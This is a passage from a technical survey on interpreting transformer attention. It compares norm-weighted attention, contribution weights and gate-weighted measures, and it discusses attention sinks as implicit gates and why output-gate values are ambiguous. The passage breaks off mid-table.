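Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, criticise the null-space correction for being binary: a weight either cancels or it doesn't. They measure instead the length of the vector that each token adds:

$$\lVert \alpha_{ij}\,v_jW_O \rVert = \alpha_{ij}\,\lVert v_jW_O \rVert$$

This is norm-weighted attention. It can differ from standard attention at any sequence length, including the short inputs for which null-space effective attention equals standard attention. In the three-token example it gives 0.90, 0.05 and 0, which match how far the output moves when we delete each token's term.

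Kobayashi and colleagues applied it to BERT, again without fine-tuning, on 992 Wikipedia sequences. Within a typical head, the length of the projected values had a standard deviation of 22% of its mean. Variation of that size wouldn't often overturn a large difference in attention if it were random. But for some kinds of token it is closely tied to the attention weight, as the rank correlations between weight and length show:

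| Token | Correlation of weight and length |
|---|---|
| Separator | −0.69 |
| Classification token | −0.34 |
| Comma and period | −0.25 |
| All others | −0.06 |

Heads tend to put large weights on separators whose projected value vectors are short, so the product of weight and vector is small. A head can therefore attend strongly to a token and still get little from it. This supports Clark and colleagues' suggestion that attention to a separator does almost nothing. Null-space effective attention leads to the same conclusion by a different method.

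Kobayashi and colleagues found that the classification token contributes little, whereas Sun and Marasović found that it keeps its attention weight. Fine-tuning may explain the difference. In Sun and Marasović's models, the classifier uses the token's final vector to produce the answer. Kobayashi and colleagues' model did not use the token for such a task.

Rarer words also tend to have longer projected value vectors. The correlation between a word's frequency rank and the length of its projected value vectors was 0.75, while the correlation between frequency rank and attention weight was only 0.06. BERT therefore reduces the contribution of common words through their value vectors, which a standard attention map doesn't show.

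Kobayashi and colleagues also tested both measures against word alignments made by people. They trained German-to-English translation models and matched each English word to the German word with the largest attention weight or the largest norm-weighted attention. An English word can be matched either when the model takes it as input or when the model is about to output it, and the error rates below (lower is better) cover both cases.

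| | Standard weights | Norm-weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Word read, best layer | 29.8 | 25.0 |
| Word read, mean of layers | 68.5 | 60.4 |
| Word produced, best layer | 47.7 | 41.4 |
| Word produced, mean of layers | 68.4 | 62.9 |

Norm-weighted attention did better in every comparison. At its best, it beat one standard alignment program, fast_align (28.4), but not another, GIZA++ (21.0). Much of the improvement came from the token that ends a sentence, which often had a large weight and a short projected value. However, the test only shows that the corrected weights agree better with human alignments, which is closer to a measure of plausibility than of faithfulness.

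A large norm also doesn't indicate what a head or layer is doing. The layer with the largest average norm had an error rate of 25.0 for the word being read but 83.0 for the word being produced. That layer evidently contributed a lot, but it would be a poor choice for studying how the model selects its next word.

### Heads A and B again

In a model with headwise output gates, the length of a token's term is $g_i\,\alpha_{ij}\,\lVert v_jW_O\rVert$. For an elementwise gate, it is $\alpha_{ij}\,\lVert (g_i \odot v_j)W_O\rVert$. The comparison of heads A and B in the previous section assumed that their projected values for the subject were about equally long. Suppose instead that A's has a length of 10 and B's a length of 1:

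| Head | Standard weight | Gate | Gate-weighted attention | Length of projected value | Length of term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 10 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.24 |

A is ahead by standard weight, B by gate-weighted attention, and A again by the length of what it adds. Leaving out the gate would be as misleading as leaving out the length. The ungated lengths are 9 for A and 0.3 for B, which would put A ahead by a factor of 30 instead of about 2.

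A tenfold difference in length is large but plausible. Kobayashi and colleagues found projected value vectors ranging in length from 0.96 to 12.66 in one head in BERT's second layer. Because this range comes from a single head, it doesn't show how much typical lengths differ between heads.

Norm-weighted attention ignores cancellation between tokens. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.5 to each of two tokens whose projected values have length 10 and point in opposite directions. Norm-weighted attention is 5 for both tokens, but the head's output is zero. Null-space effective attention would correctly be zero for both. When several heads produce opposing vectors for the same token, Kobayashi and colleagues account for the cancellation by summing the vectors across the layer before taking the length. This method still misses cancellation between different tokens.

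### The direction of the projected value

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, account for cancellation by comparing the direction of each term with the direction of the total. Let $o_i = \sum_h c_i^h$ be the output of the whole attention layer at position $i$. In a model without gates, the contribution weight of token $j$ in head $h$ is

$$\frac{\langle o_i,\ \alpha_{ij}^h\,v_j^hW_O^h\rangle}{\lVert o_i\rVert^2} = \alpha_{ij}^h\;\frac{\lVert v_j^hW_O^h\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\;\cos(o_i,\ v_j^hW_O^h)$$

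The angle brackets denote a dot product. The three factors on the right-hand side are the attention weight, the length of the projected value relative to the output, and the cosine of the angle between the projected value and the output. A term at right angles to the output has a contribution weight of zero, and a term that points against the output has a negative weight. The contribution weights sum to one over all tokens and heads in the layer.

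This is the inter-head version. For the intra-head version, one replaces the layer's output $o_i$ with the head's own contribution $c_i^h$, and the weights then sum to one within each head. The three-token example shows how the intra-head version compares with the other measures:

| Measure | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard weight | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Null-space effective attention | 0.425 | −0.425 | 0 | 0 |
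| Efficient attention | 0.758 | −0.092 | 0.333 | 1 |
| Norm-weighted attention | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Contribution weight | 1.06 | −0.06 | 0 | 1 |

Token 1 contributes 106% of the output and token 2 contributes −6%. This is the only one of the five measures that gets both the sign and the relative size of the contributions right.

Direction could reverse the order of A and B again. If A's term, with length 0.45, has a cosine of 0.2 with the layer's output, its component in that direction is only 0.09. B's term is shorter, at 0.24, but with a cosine of 0.9 its component would be about 0.22.

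Cunningham and Muça Cirone measured how well some of the factors predict the contribution weights in Llama-3.1-8B. For tokens after the first, attention weights alone explained 45% of the variance, the product of weight and length explained 58%, and the product of weight and cosine explained 83%. All three together would explain all of it, by definition. Leaving out direction therefore loses more than leaving out length in this model. For the first token, the usual attention sink, attention weight explained only 8% of the variance.

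To test whether contribution weights identify the tokens that matter, they scored every token in every head by its average absolute contribution to its own position and all later ones. Then they set the projected values of the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring tokens to zero and measured the change in perplexity. If a score is good, removing the top tokens should raise perplexity a lot and removing the bottom ones should raise it very little. They compared contribution weights with standard weights, norm-weighted attention, and norm-weighted attention divided by the length of the layer's output.

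On GSM8K, a set of math problems, contribution weights did best at every removal rate for all four models (Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B). Norm-weighted attention came second, slightly better with the division than without, and standard weights came last. The order was mostly the same on ordinary web text. With contribution weights, Llama-3.1-8B could also lose more tokens before its accuracy fell on tasks such as BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions.

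These tests left attention sinks in place. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone allowed sinks to be removed, deleting the tokens with the highest standard weights made the models collapse immediately, while deleting by contribution weight did gradual damage. They take this as evidence against standard weights, which they say treat a structural token as an important one. But they judge a score better if removing its top tokens does more harm, and by that criterion standard weights would be better here. The results support using contribution weights to rank the tokens that carry content, but don't show that a token with a low contribution weight is safe to remove. It wasn't safe in Qwen3-8B, which has several sinks. Most of the measures ranked those sinks low, and removing them hurt performance early.

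Cunningham and Muça Cirone write that including direction reduces the average weight on the first token further than length alone does. This is true of the 8B version of Llama, where the first token's share is 0.708 by standard weight, 0.159 by norm-weighted attention and 0.142 by contribution weight. In the 1B version, however, length reduces the share from 0.632 to 0.147, but direction raises it again to 0.243. Their figures for the 3B version are identical to those for the 8B version, which may be a mistake. The large drop from the standard weight appears in every case and agrees with what Kobayashi and colleagues found for separators in BERT.

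None of the four models in the removal tests has an output gate, which would affect the two versions of the measure very differently. A headwise gate cancels out of the intra-head version because it multiplies both the token's term and the head's contribution, so $g_i^2$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator. A head therefore has the same intra-head contribution weights whether its gate is open or nearly closed. The inter-head version does reflect the gate, because a head with a small gate supplies less of the layer's output. But it measures shares of a total, so if every gate in a layer fell by half, all the contribution weights would stay the same while the layer's output halved. Anyone using these weights on a gated model should also report the length of $o_i$.

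### Gate values are not comparable across heads

In the last version of the example, A wrote a longer vector than B, even though A's gate is 0.05 and B's is 0.80. A gate's value is a poor measure of how much a head contributes unless one also knows the scale of the vectors the gate multiplies, and that scale is partly arbitrary.

*Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) describes the underlying symmetry for heads without gates. Multiplying a head's value matrix by any positive number and dividing its output matrix by the same number leaves the head's contribution unchanged. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) makes the more general point that the attention output determines only the product $W_VW_O$, not the two matrices separately.

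A headwise gate is one more factor in the same product, so a constant can move between the gate and the output projection too. For any positive $k$,

$$(k\,g_i)\sum_{j \le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j\left(\tfrac{1}{k}W_O\right) = g_i\sum_{j \le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_jW_O$$

If $k = 10$ for head A, its gate on the verb rises from 0.05 to 0.5, the length of its projected value falls from 10 to 1, and the head adds the same vector as before. If we rescale the gate and the value this way at every position, the two versions of A always produce the same output, even though the gate on the verb looks nearly closed in one and is half open in the other.

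The sigmoid that produces the gate complicates this, because its output can't exceed 1 and multiplying it by a constant does not in general give another sigmoid of the same kind. When gates are small, though, the sigmoid is close to an exponential, so subtracting a constant from its input divides its output by a nearly constant factor. For example, an input of −4 gives a gate of 0.0180, and an input of −4.69 gives 0.0091, about half as much. Training could therefore settle on quite different average levels for a mostly small gate, with larger or smaller matrices to compensate. There is less freedom when the gate is often close to 1, but even then a head with low gates and a large $W_O$ can contribute as much as a head with high gates and a small $W_O$.

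A mean gate near 0.1 therefore doesn't show that a head loses nine tenths of its contribution, because the model may have learned larger values or a larger output projection $W_O$ to compensate. This fits the finding by Qiu and colleagues that gated outputs end up about as large as ungated ones. They measured the outputs before the output projection, so the compensation they saw came from the values. Their measurements wouldn't show any further compensation in $W_O$.

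With an elementwise gate, the same problem affects each channel independently, because multiplying a channel's gate by a constant and dividing the corresponding row of $W_O$ by it leaves the head's output unchanged. A channel with a gate of 0.9 therefore doesn't necessarily contribute more to the output than one with a gate of 0.1, and an average over channels combines numbers on different scales. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* points out that in an ungated head, any change of basis in the values leaves the output unchanged if the output projection undoes it. An elementwise gate acts on each channel separately, so generally mixing channels changes the output, and only rescaling or reordering them can still leave it unchanged.

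Rescaling doesn't affect comparisons within one head, because the constant cancels in a ratio. If A's gate is 0.05 at one token and 0.5 at another, A passes on ten times as much of its output at the second. Between heads in the same layer, lengths or contribution weights that include the gate and $W_O$ are safer to compare, because rescaling leaves them unchanged, while it can change the length of $v_j$ before the output projection.

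Even these measures are less reliable for comparisons between layers. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone ranked tokens across the whole model instead of within each layer, contribution weights still did better than standard weights in most cases, but by less, and the results for Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B became erratic. They cite earlier findings that later layers can matter much less than earlier ones, so equal scores at different depths don't necessarily mean equal influence.

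The arbitrary scale also affects the gate-weighted retrieval score from the previous section, which replaced each hit by the value of the gate. A retrieval head with small gates and long projected values would rank low on that score even if it wrote the copied token's information strongly into the residual stream. Dividing each gate by the head's average would remove the arbitrary constant, but also any indication of how much the head writes. Weighting each hit by $g_i\,\lVert v_jW_O\rVert$, where $j$ is the copied token, avoids both problems for heads in the same layer, but requires a new threshold because 0.01 would no longer be meaningful.

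## Attention sinks as gates in models that have none

Models without output gates also have heads that add almost nothing at many positions. At those positions, the heads put most of their attention on a token whose value vector is close to zero. In 2023, Xiao and colleagues reported that language models often give the first token a large share of attention regardless of its meaning, and called this an attention sink.

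In the usual explanation, which Fu and colleagues adopt, a head's attention weights at each position must sum to one even when no token is useful there. The head can still write almost nothing by spreading its weight over values that cancel, but the right combination differs from text to text. Putting the weight on one token whose value is close to zero works in every text. The first token suits this role because every later position can attend to it, and because it can attend only to itself and so carries little information. In the ungated models that Fu and colleagues measured, the first token's value vector was close to zero in length, unlike those of later tokens.

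*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* proves that a strong sink can silence a head only if its value is small. Suppose that a sink takes at least $1-\epsilon$ of the attention, that the head's output is no longer than $\delta$, and that no value is longer than $V_{\max}$. Then the sink's value $v_s$ satisfies

$$\lVert v_s\rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

If the sink takes 95% of the attention, the longest value vector has length 1, and the output has length at most 0.05, then the sink's value vector has length at most about 0.105. The other tokens have too little weight to cancel enough of a longer vector to keep the output that small.

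The same paper shows a small model learning this arrangement. The researchers trained a single head on sequences of 32 random vectors. At some positions the correct result was the input itself, so the head had to add nothing to the residual stream. At the others the correct result was zero, so the head had to cancel the input. A fixed token at the start did not count towards the error. The trained head gave that token 99.3% of its attention from the positions where it had to add nothing, and 1.2% from the others. The token's projected value had a length of 0.063, against 7.87 for ordinary tokens. The researchers then changed one thing at a time:

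| Change to the trained head | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.019 |
| Set the sink's value to zero | 0.019 |
| Give the sink an ordinary token's value | 0.500 |
| Remove attention to the sink and rescale the rest | 0.144 |

The third row shows that the same attention weights do a lot of damage when the sink has an ordinary value vector. The head normally contributes almost nothing only because the sink's value vector is close to zero.

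In a related version of the task, sinks formed fastest when about half the positions required no update, but they also formed when far fewer or far more did. They even formed when the head only had to shrink its output, as a partly closed gate does, rather than remove it.

### The implicit gate

The shrinking has an exact form. Number the first token 0, let $A_{\text{sink}}$ be its weight in the row for position $i$, and assume that its value is zero. Fu and colleagues drop the sink from the sum and rescale the remaining weights so that they sum to one:

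$$y_i = \sum_{j \ne 0}\alpha_{ij}v_j = (1-A_{\text{sink}})\sum_{j\ne 0}\tilde\alpha_{ij}v_j, \qquad \tilde\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\alpha_{ij}}{1-A_{\text{sink}}}$$

The factor $1-A_{\text{sink}}$ is the implicit gate. It multiplies the whole output of the head, just as a headwise output gate does. (It is also a special case of Wang's lemma on value gates, with a gate of 0 on the sink and 1 on every other token.)

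The implicit gate is also a sigmoid. Let $s_{ij}$ be the scaled scores that go into the softmax, and let $L_i = \log\sum_{j\ne 0}\exp(s_{ij})$, which is a little above the highest score among the other tokens when one of them stands out. Then

$$1-A_{\text{sink}} = \frac{e^{L_i}}{e^{L_i}+e^{s_{i0}}} = \sigma(L_i - s_{i0})$$

In a model with a learned sink, such as gpt-oss, a learned constant $b$ replaces the first token's score. $L_i$ then covers all the real tokens, and the gate is $\sigma(L_i - b)$. A learned sink has no value vector, so this version needs no assumption about values.

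The equivalence also works in the other direction. With $L_i = \log Z_i$, the extra term in the softmax denominator that *Step 3.5 Flash* derives for a headwise gate, $e^{-z_i}Z_i$, is $\exp(L_i - z_i)$. The gate therefore acts like a sink whose score is $L_i - z_i$:

| Design | Score of the sink | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| First token as sink | $s_{i0}$ | $\sigma(L_i - s_{i0})$ |
| Learned sink | $b$ | $\sigma(L_i - b)$ |
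| Headwise output gate | $L_i - z_i$ | $\sigma(z_i)$ |

For example, take the earlier scores of 2, 1 and 0, which give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Here $L_i$ is 2.41. If we add a sink with a score of 5 and no value, it takes 93% of the row, and the implicit gate is $\sigma(2.41-5) = 0.07$. A headwise gate with an input of −2.59 would have the same value:

| | Sink | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Output gate |
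|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head with a sink | 0.930 | 0.046 | 0.017 | 0.006 | none |
| Head with a gate | none | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

If the two heads have the same values and output projection, they write the same vector, though their attention maps look nothing alike.

But they would behave differently on other inputs. The two sink formulas contain $L_i$, so their gates open when some token matches the query well. If the three scores rise by 2 and the sink's score stays at 5, the implicit gate goes from 0.07 to 0.36. The output gate stays at 0.07, because it depends only on the residual stream at position $i$ and not on the keys. An output gate can therefore stay closed when a token matches the query well, or open when none does, unless earlier layers have put the relevant information into the residual stream.

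The equivalence also helps explain why StepFun wanted a gate or a learned sink in the layers with a 512-token window. In a longer text, most positions in these layers can't attend to the first token, so a head can't use it as a sink from those positions.

### Scoring heads by their average gate

Fu and colleagues use these equivalences to score heads in all three kinds of model on one definition. A head's importance is its gate averaged over all tokens in a batch:

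$$\text{Imp}^h = \frac{1}{|\mathcal T|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal T} G_i^h$$

Here $\mathcal T$ is the set of tokens, and $G_i^h$ is $1-A_{\text{sink}}$ in models without output gates and the sigmoid gate in models with them. For Qwen3-Next, which has elementwise gates, $G_i^h$ is the gate averaged over the channels of each head. The models ran on 500 math problems from GSM8K.

Fu and colleagues present the scores as heatmaps for LLaMA-3.1-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-Next, one model for each of the three designs. In each model, some heads have consistently high scores and many have very low ones. They call this head collapse, by analogy with mixture-of-experts layers, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks and can end up overusing some of them. In the Llama, Qwen and gpt-oss families, the imbalance was greater in larger models.

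They also trained models of 0.6, 1 and 2 billion parameters with each design and tracked the spread of scores within layers (the standard deviation divided by the mean). The spread grew early in training and then levelled off. It grew fastest with output gates, which exist from the first step. It grew more slowly in models with neither gates nor a learned sink, where the first token's value has to shrink before attention to it can act as a gate. This timing fits the idea that the sink is a gate that has to develop during training.

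As a measure of what heads contribute, though, the score has a large gap. For a headwise gate, or a sink whose value is zero, the length of a head's contribution is

$$\lVert c_i\rVert = G_i\,\Big\lVert\sum_j\tilde\alpha_{ij}\,v_jW_O\Big\rVert$$

where $\tilde\alpha_{ij}$ are the rescaled weights, or simply the standard weights in a gated head. The score averages the first factor and ignores the second, which can differ greatly between heads. It also doesn't depend on which of the ordinary tokens a head attends to. A head that puts all its weight on commas with very short projected values scores close to 1.

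Gate scores from different designs are also hard to compare. An implicit gate is a share of attention, so a mean of 0.2 in LLaMA-3.1-8B shows that, on average, 80% of the head's attention goes to the first token. The same mean in Qwen3-Next has no such fixed meaning, because the scale of an output gate is partly arbitrary.

Averaging over tokens also hides where a head's gate is open. The head from the small experiment had an implicit gate of about 0.01 where it had to add nothing and 0.99 elsewhere. If both kinds of position were equally common, its score would be 0.5, the same as a head whose gate is always half open. A head whose gate opens fully at only one token in fifty scores about 0.02, even if it supplies the answer at that token.

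Fu and colleagues offer indirect support for the score. They added a penalty for unequal scores during training, and average accuracy rose by 0.15 to 1.40 points in all nine combinations of size and design. This is good evidence that the penalty helps training, but it could help even if the score doesn't measure contribution accurately.

Another result from Fu and colleagues counts against the score. When they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with the penalty on every head, nearly all the scores became uniformly high, which would indicate that the heads were in balanced use. They concluded that the heads were still used unequally and that the weaker ones had merely opened their gates to match the dominant ones. They changed the method to exempt the top heads in each layer from the penalty. If heads with equal scores can be used unequally, the score should be reported with another measure of use.

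### More than one sink at a time

Fu and colleagues are open about another limit, which is that a row can contain several sinks. They suggest a more general gate,

$$G_i = 1-\sum_{j\in S}\alpha_{ij}$$

where $S$ is the set of everything that absorbs attention without contributing much. In DeepSeek-V4, for instance, the first token can still receive substantial attention even though the model has a learned sink. If the learned sink takes 0.3 of a row and the first token takes 0.5, counting only the learned sink gives a gate of 0.7, but the true figure is 0.2.

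Deciding what belongs in $S$ is harder. Punctuation marks can attract a lot of attention, but they often gather information from the words before them, so attention to a comma isn't necessarily wasted. Fu and colleagues suggest looking for tokens that combine high attention with a short value vector. Kobayashi and colleagues identified BERT's separators as near-empty in a similar way.

A gated head may also have a hidden sink. Suppose its output gate is 0.8, but 90% of its attention goes to a token with a near-zero value vector. The other tokens receive a weight of only 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08, yet the head's score is 0.8. Fu and colleagues do not establish how common this is. Gate-weighted attention to the other tokens would be correctly small in such a head, because it multiplies the gate by the attention those tokens receive.

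### Sinks that broadcast

A sink acts as an implicit gate only when its value is close to zero. Such a do-nothing sink lets a head leave the residual stream almost unchanged. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* shows that other sinks, called broadcast sinks, have ordinary values and give many positions the same vector. Both kinds look like a vertical stripe in the attention map.

The paper separates them with two measurements. One is the length of the sink's value divided by the average length of the other tokens' values. The other is the stable rank of the head's output. If the rows of a matrix $U$ are the vectors that a head produces at each position, its stable rank is

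$$\text{sr}(U) = \frac{\lVert U\rVert_F^2}{\lVert U\rVert_2^2}$$

The stable rank of a matrix is the sum of the squares of its entries divided by the square of its largest singular value. It is 1 if every row is a multiple of the same vector, and higher if the rows point in many directions. A very short value vector suggests a do-nothing sink. A value vector of ordinary length, together with a stable rank near 1, suggests broadcasting.

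A second small model shows that a sink can carry content. The task was to pick out one token from a sequence and add a rotated copy of it to every position. The trained two-layer model sent over 90% of its attention in both layers to the chosen token. The researchers then replaced that token's value in the second layer with the value of the token chosen in another sequence. The output at every position shifted towards the output expected for the other token, with a cosine similarity of 0.94 between the actual and expected change. The same replacement in the first layer gave a similarity of only 0.16, although attention to the chosen token was almost as strong there.

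Both kinds of sink occur in DINOv2, a family of vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens and let every patch attend to every other. In the largest DINOv2 model, sinks in the early and middle layers mostly had values less than a fifth of the usual length, while many in the deeper layers had ordinary values and a stable rank near 1. The researchers tested the difference by changing the sinks and measuring how much the final patch representations moved:

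| Change | Do-nothing sinks | Broadcast sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Set the sink's value to zero | Little effect | Large effect |
| Use the head's average sink value, or one from another image | Little effect | Much smaller effect than an ordinary value |
| Use an ordinary token's value | Large effect | Large effect |
| Remove attention to the sink | Large effect | Large effect |

Given the second row, the word "broadcast" needs qualifying. If a sink value from another image works nearly as well, the head mostly adds the same vector whatever the image shows. The sinks in the tested heads therefore seem to supply something closer to a constant than to a summary of the image.

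With a broadcast sink, the head's output has a term that the implicit gate leaves out:

$$y_i = A_{\text{sink}}v_0 + (1-A_{\text{sink}})\sum_{j\ne 0}\tilde\alpha_{ij}v_j$$

If the sink weight is again 0.93 and all the values, including the sink's, have length 1, the sink's term has length 0.93 and the rest of the output has length at most 0.07. The implicit gate of 0.07 still correctly describes how much the head passes on from other tokens, but it greatly understates how much the head writes in total.

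This probably happens in language models too. Fu and colleagues checked their assumption by setting the first token's value to zero, either in every head or only in heads where the first token received more than 75% of the attention on average:

| Model and test | No change | Zero in high-sink heads | Zero in all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, average of nine tests | 70.4 | 70.4 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU (general knowledge) | 75.4 | 75.5 | 50.3 |
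| Qwen3-14B, average of nine tests | 66.9 | 67.1 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, MMLU | 79.1 | 79.1 | 74.7 |

Zeroing the first token's value in all heads lowers the MMLU score by 25 points, which is not a negligible loss, although they describe it as one. In the high-sink heads, that value does seem dispensable, and the implicit gate is a good approximation for those heads. Some of the other heads in Qwen3-8B evidently use the first token's value. It can't be a summary of the text, because the first token in a language model cannot attend to later tokens. A fixed vector, like the one in the vision models, would be consistent with this.

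### What output gates do to the maps

If sinks exist because heads need a way to add nothing, they should be weaker in a model with output gates. Qiu and colleagues found that adding an output gate reduced the first token's average share of attention across layers from 46.7% to 4.8%. In layer 21, its share fell from 83% to 4%.

They attribute this to sparse gates on the head's output that depend on the attending token. This makes sense because a first-token sink can close one head at one position and leave it open at the next. A gate on the values has the same setting for every position that attends to a given token, and a gate shared by all heads can't close one head while leaving another open. Both designs should therefore leave more of the gating to the sink, and so more attention on the first token, than a separate output gate for each head does.

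The change extends beyond the first column of the map. Qiu and colleagues found that attention in the final layer was more concentrated on individual tokens in the gated model than in the baseline. Fu and colleagues projected the queries and keys of several models onto two dimensions. In models that use the first token as a sink, the queries cluster near that token's key, while the other keys lie far away. They argue that this leaves less room for distinguishing between the other tokens. Models with learned sinks or output gates showed no such split. A two-dimensional projection is weak evidence about vectors with around 128 dimensions, but it gives some reason to think that gated and ungated maps differ by more than the first-column stripe.

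Vision models complicate the story. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* reports on image models trained with and without an elementwise output gate. The researchers counted a head as having a sink if at least 90% of the tokens gave half or more of their attention to the same token. The figures are sinks per image, out of 368 heads:

| | Do-nothing | Broadcast | All sinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
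| Output gate | 0.00 | 3.80 | 3.88 |

Do-nothing sinks disappeared, as expected, but the total number of sinks rose more than eightfold. The researchers conclude that gating shifts shared computation towards broadcast sinks. Each row comes from a single trained model. The rise in broadcast sinks also appeared under stricter definitions of a sink, but the fall in do-nothing sinks did not, because the ungated model had almost none under those definitions.

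The rise could also come partly from how the count classifies sinks, which is by the length of their values before the gate. A gated head can attend to a token with an ordinary value and add nothing, because the gate removes the result, but the count would still label that sink a broadcast sink. Some of the 3.80 broadcast sinks could therefore belong to idle heads, whose sinks no longer need empty values. In a further model, the researchers added a separate route for shared information and penalised attention for carrying it, which cut broadcast sinks to 0.53. The gate values of these heads would show whether they are idle, but the drop to 0.53 does not, because the penalty also applied to the output before the gate.

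These results don't contradict those of Qiu and colleagues, because the average share of attention can fall while a few heads develop strong sinks. The vision models are also trained differently and let tokens attend in both directions. But the results show that models with added gates can still have striped maps.

None of these studies directly tested what their findings mean for reading attention maps, so the following is an inference. In a model without gates, a stripe on the first token suggests that a head may be idle. The head may still be active if the sink broadcasts, which can be checked quickly by measuring the length of the sink's projected value. In a gated model, a missing stripe doesn't show that a head is active, because a head like A in the earlier example can be idle while it attends to an ordinary word.

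## When a low value means weak attention and when it means a closed gate

In the earlier example, head A gives the subject a standard weight of 0.90, but its gate is only 0.05. Suppose that the same layer has another head, C, with the two numbers the other way round:

| Head | Standard weight on the subject | Gate | Gate-weighted attention | The same with the gate at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.90 |
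| C | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 | 0.05 |

If both heads have the same projected value for the subject, they add the same vector for it. But A attends almost entirely to the subject and its gate removes most of the result, while C attends mostly to other words and its gate lets most of the result through.

The ambiguity follows from a short argument:

1. With a headwise gate, the gate and the standard weight affect a token's term only through their product.
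2. Many pairs of numbers have the same product. A product of 0.045 fits any standard weight from 0.045 to 1, with the gate making up the difference.
3. Heads with the same product can respond very differently to a change in the gate. If the input to A's gate rose from −2.94 to 0, the gate would rise to 0.5 and the product to 0.45. C's product can't exceed 0.05 unless its attention changes.
4. So a single product shows how much the head passed on from that token, as far as weights can show it, but not why it passed on so little.

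The conclusion applies only to a single product. The products in a complete row sum to the gate, so A's row sums to 0.05 and C's to 0.90, and dividing a row by its sum gives back the standard weights. Someone who keeps only one entry of the row, or an average, can no longer separate the gate from the standard weights.

A and C are tied in how much information they wrote about the subject at this verb, and the reason for a low value is irrelevant to that comparison. The reason is essential for predicting what the heads will do on other sentences, because A could write a lot of information about the subject wherever its gate opens.

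### What averaging hides

Averages over many tokens lose more. Suppose that a head has gates of 0.9 and 0.1 at two tokens, and gives the word of interest standard weights of 0.1 and 0.9. The result depends on which gate goes with which weight:

| Pairing | Mean gate | Mean weight | Product of the means | Mean product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High gate with low weight | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| High gate with high weight | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.41 |

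Anyone who reports the mean gate and the mean weight would describe these two heads identically, although one passes on more than four times as much as the other. The missing piece is the covariance between gate and weight:

$$\overline{g\alpha} = \bar g\,\bar\alpha + \text{cov}(g,\alpha)$$

The covariance is −0.16 in the first case and 0.16 in the second. Fu and colleagues' importance score averages only the gate, so it can't reflect this difference.

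Averaging the products is better, but the original ambiguity remains. A head with a gate of 0.3 and an attention weight of 0.3 at both tokens also has a mean product of 0.09, though it never attends strongly or opens its gate far.

Averaging elementwise gates over channels causes a similar loss. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, Kim, Shin and Park (2026) recorded attention outputs before and after the gate in a gated Qwen model with about a billion parameters. They split the outputs into patterns across token positions, and compared patterns that closely follow the attention paid to sinks with patterns that don't. After they put all channels on a common scale, the gates preserved 74% of the energy (roughly, the variance) in the sink-like patterns and 94.5% in the others. Replacing each gate with its average over channels raised these figures to 95.7% and 99.0%, which removed most of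 the difference between the two kinds of pattern.

### Separating the gate from the attention

The simplest remedy is to report the gate and the standard weight separately, which distinguishes A from C. A gate's scale is partly arbitrary, though, so it is safer to compare A's gate of 0.05 with the same head's gates at other tokens. If A's gate is usually near 0.05, the low value is not specific to this verb.

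Separate averages would still not show which gate values go with which weights, so a plot should have one point for each pair of query and source token, with the gate on one axis and the weight on the other. On logarithmic axes, pairs with the same product lie on a straight diagonal line, and A and C are near opposite ends of the same line. A text of 1,000 tokens has about 500,000 such pairs per head, so in practice one has to plot a selection, such as the link from each verb to its subject. For an elementwise gate, one can use the length of the output after gating divided by its length before gating as the gate value.

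Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

$$\log(g_i\alpha_{ij}) = \log g_i + \log\alpha_{ij}$$

For A, the gate's term is −3.00 and the attention term is −0.11. For C, the two values are swapped. This shows which factor makes the value low, but only relative to a head whose gate and weight are both 1, which is a strange standard if no head comes close to it. Logarithms also exaggerate differences between negligible weights, such as a millionth and a billionth.

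Averaging the logarithms makes the pairing problem worse, although the two averages then add up exactly. In the two-token example, the products are 0.09 and 0.09 in one case and 0.81 and 0.01 in the other. Averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 0.09 in both cases, so the two heads now get the same value.

Comparing the length of the head's projected output with and without the gate can also rule out the gate as the cause. If the output is already short without the gate, the cause must be the values or how they combine. This comparison covers the head's whole output, though, so measuring how much came from the subject requires comparing the subject's own term with and without the gate.

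### Forcing the gate open

A more active test is to set A's gate to 1 and run the rest of the model. If A's information about the subject is useful or would interfere with something, the model's predictions should change.

However, a fully open gate may be far from its usual value. Going by the averages Qiu and colleagues report, setting every gate to 1 would multiply a typical contribution by about six with headwise gates and perhaps 14 with elementwise ones. A's contribution would grow by a factor of 20.

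Later layers would then receive vectors unlike those in training. Suppose the residual stream has length 10 and the attention layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to it. With the gates open, the added vector has length 14. The next layer normalises the sum, so the attention layer's share of the normalised vector rises from 0.10 to 0.81, and the share of everything else falls from nearly 1 to 0.58. If the predictions get worse, the cause could be the loss of that other information rather than anything A added about the subject.

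Experiments on a different kind of gate show how hard the results are to interpret. Farazi, Ramasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *The Gate Always Closes*, gave vision-language models, which take in images and text, an extra input describing how regions of an image relate. A learned gate controlled the input, and in training it ended at or near zero in every design. They then forced some of the gates open:

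| Model | Learned gate (absolute value) | Effect of forcing it open |
|---|---|---|
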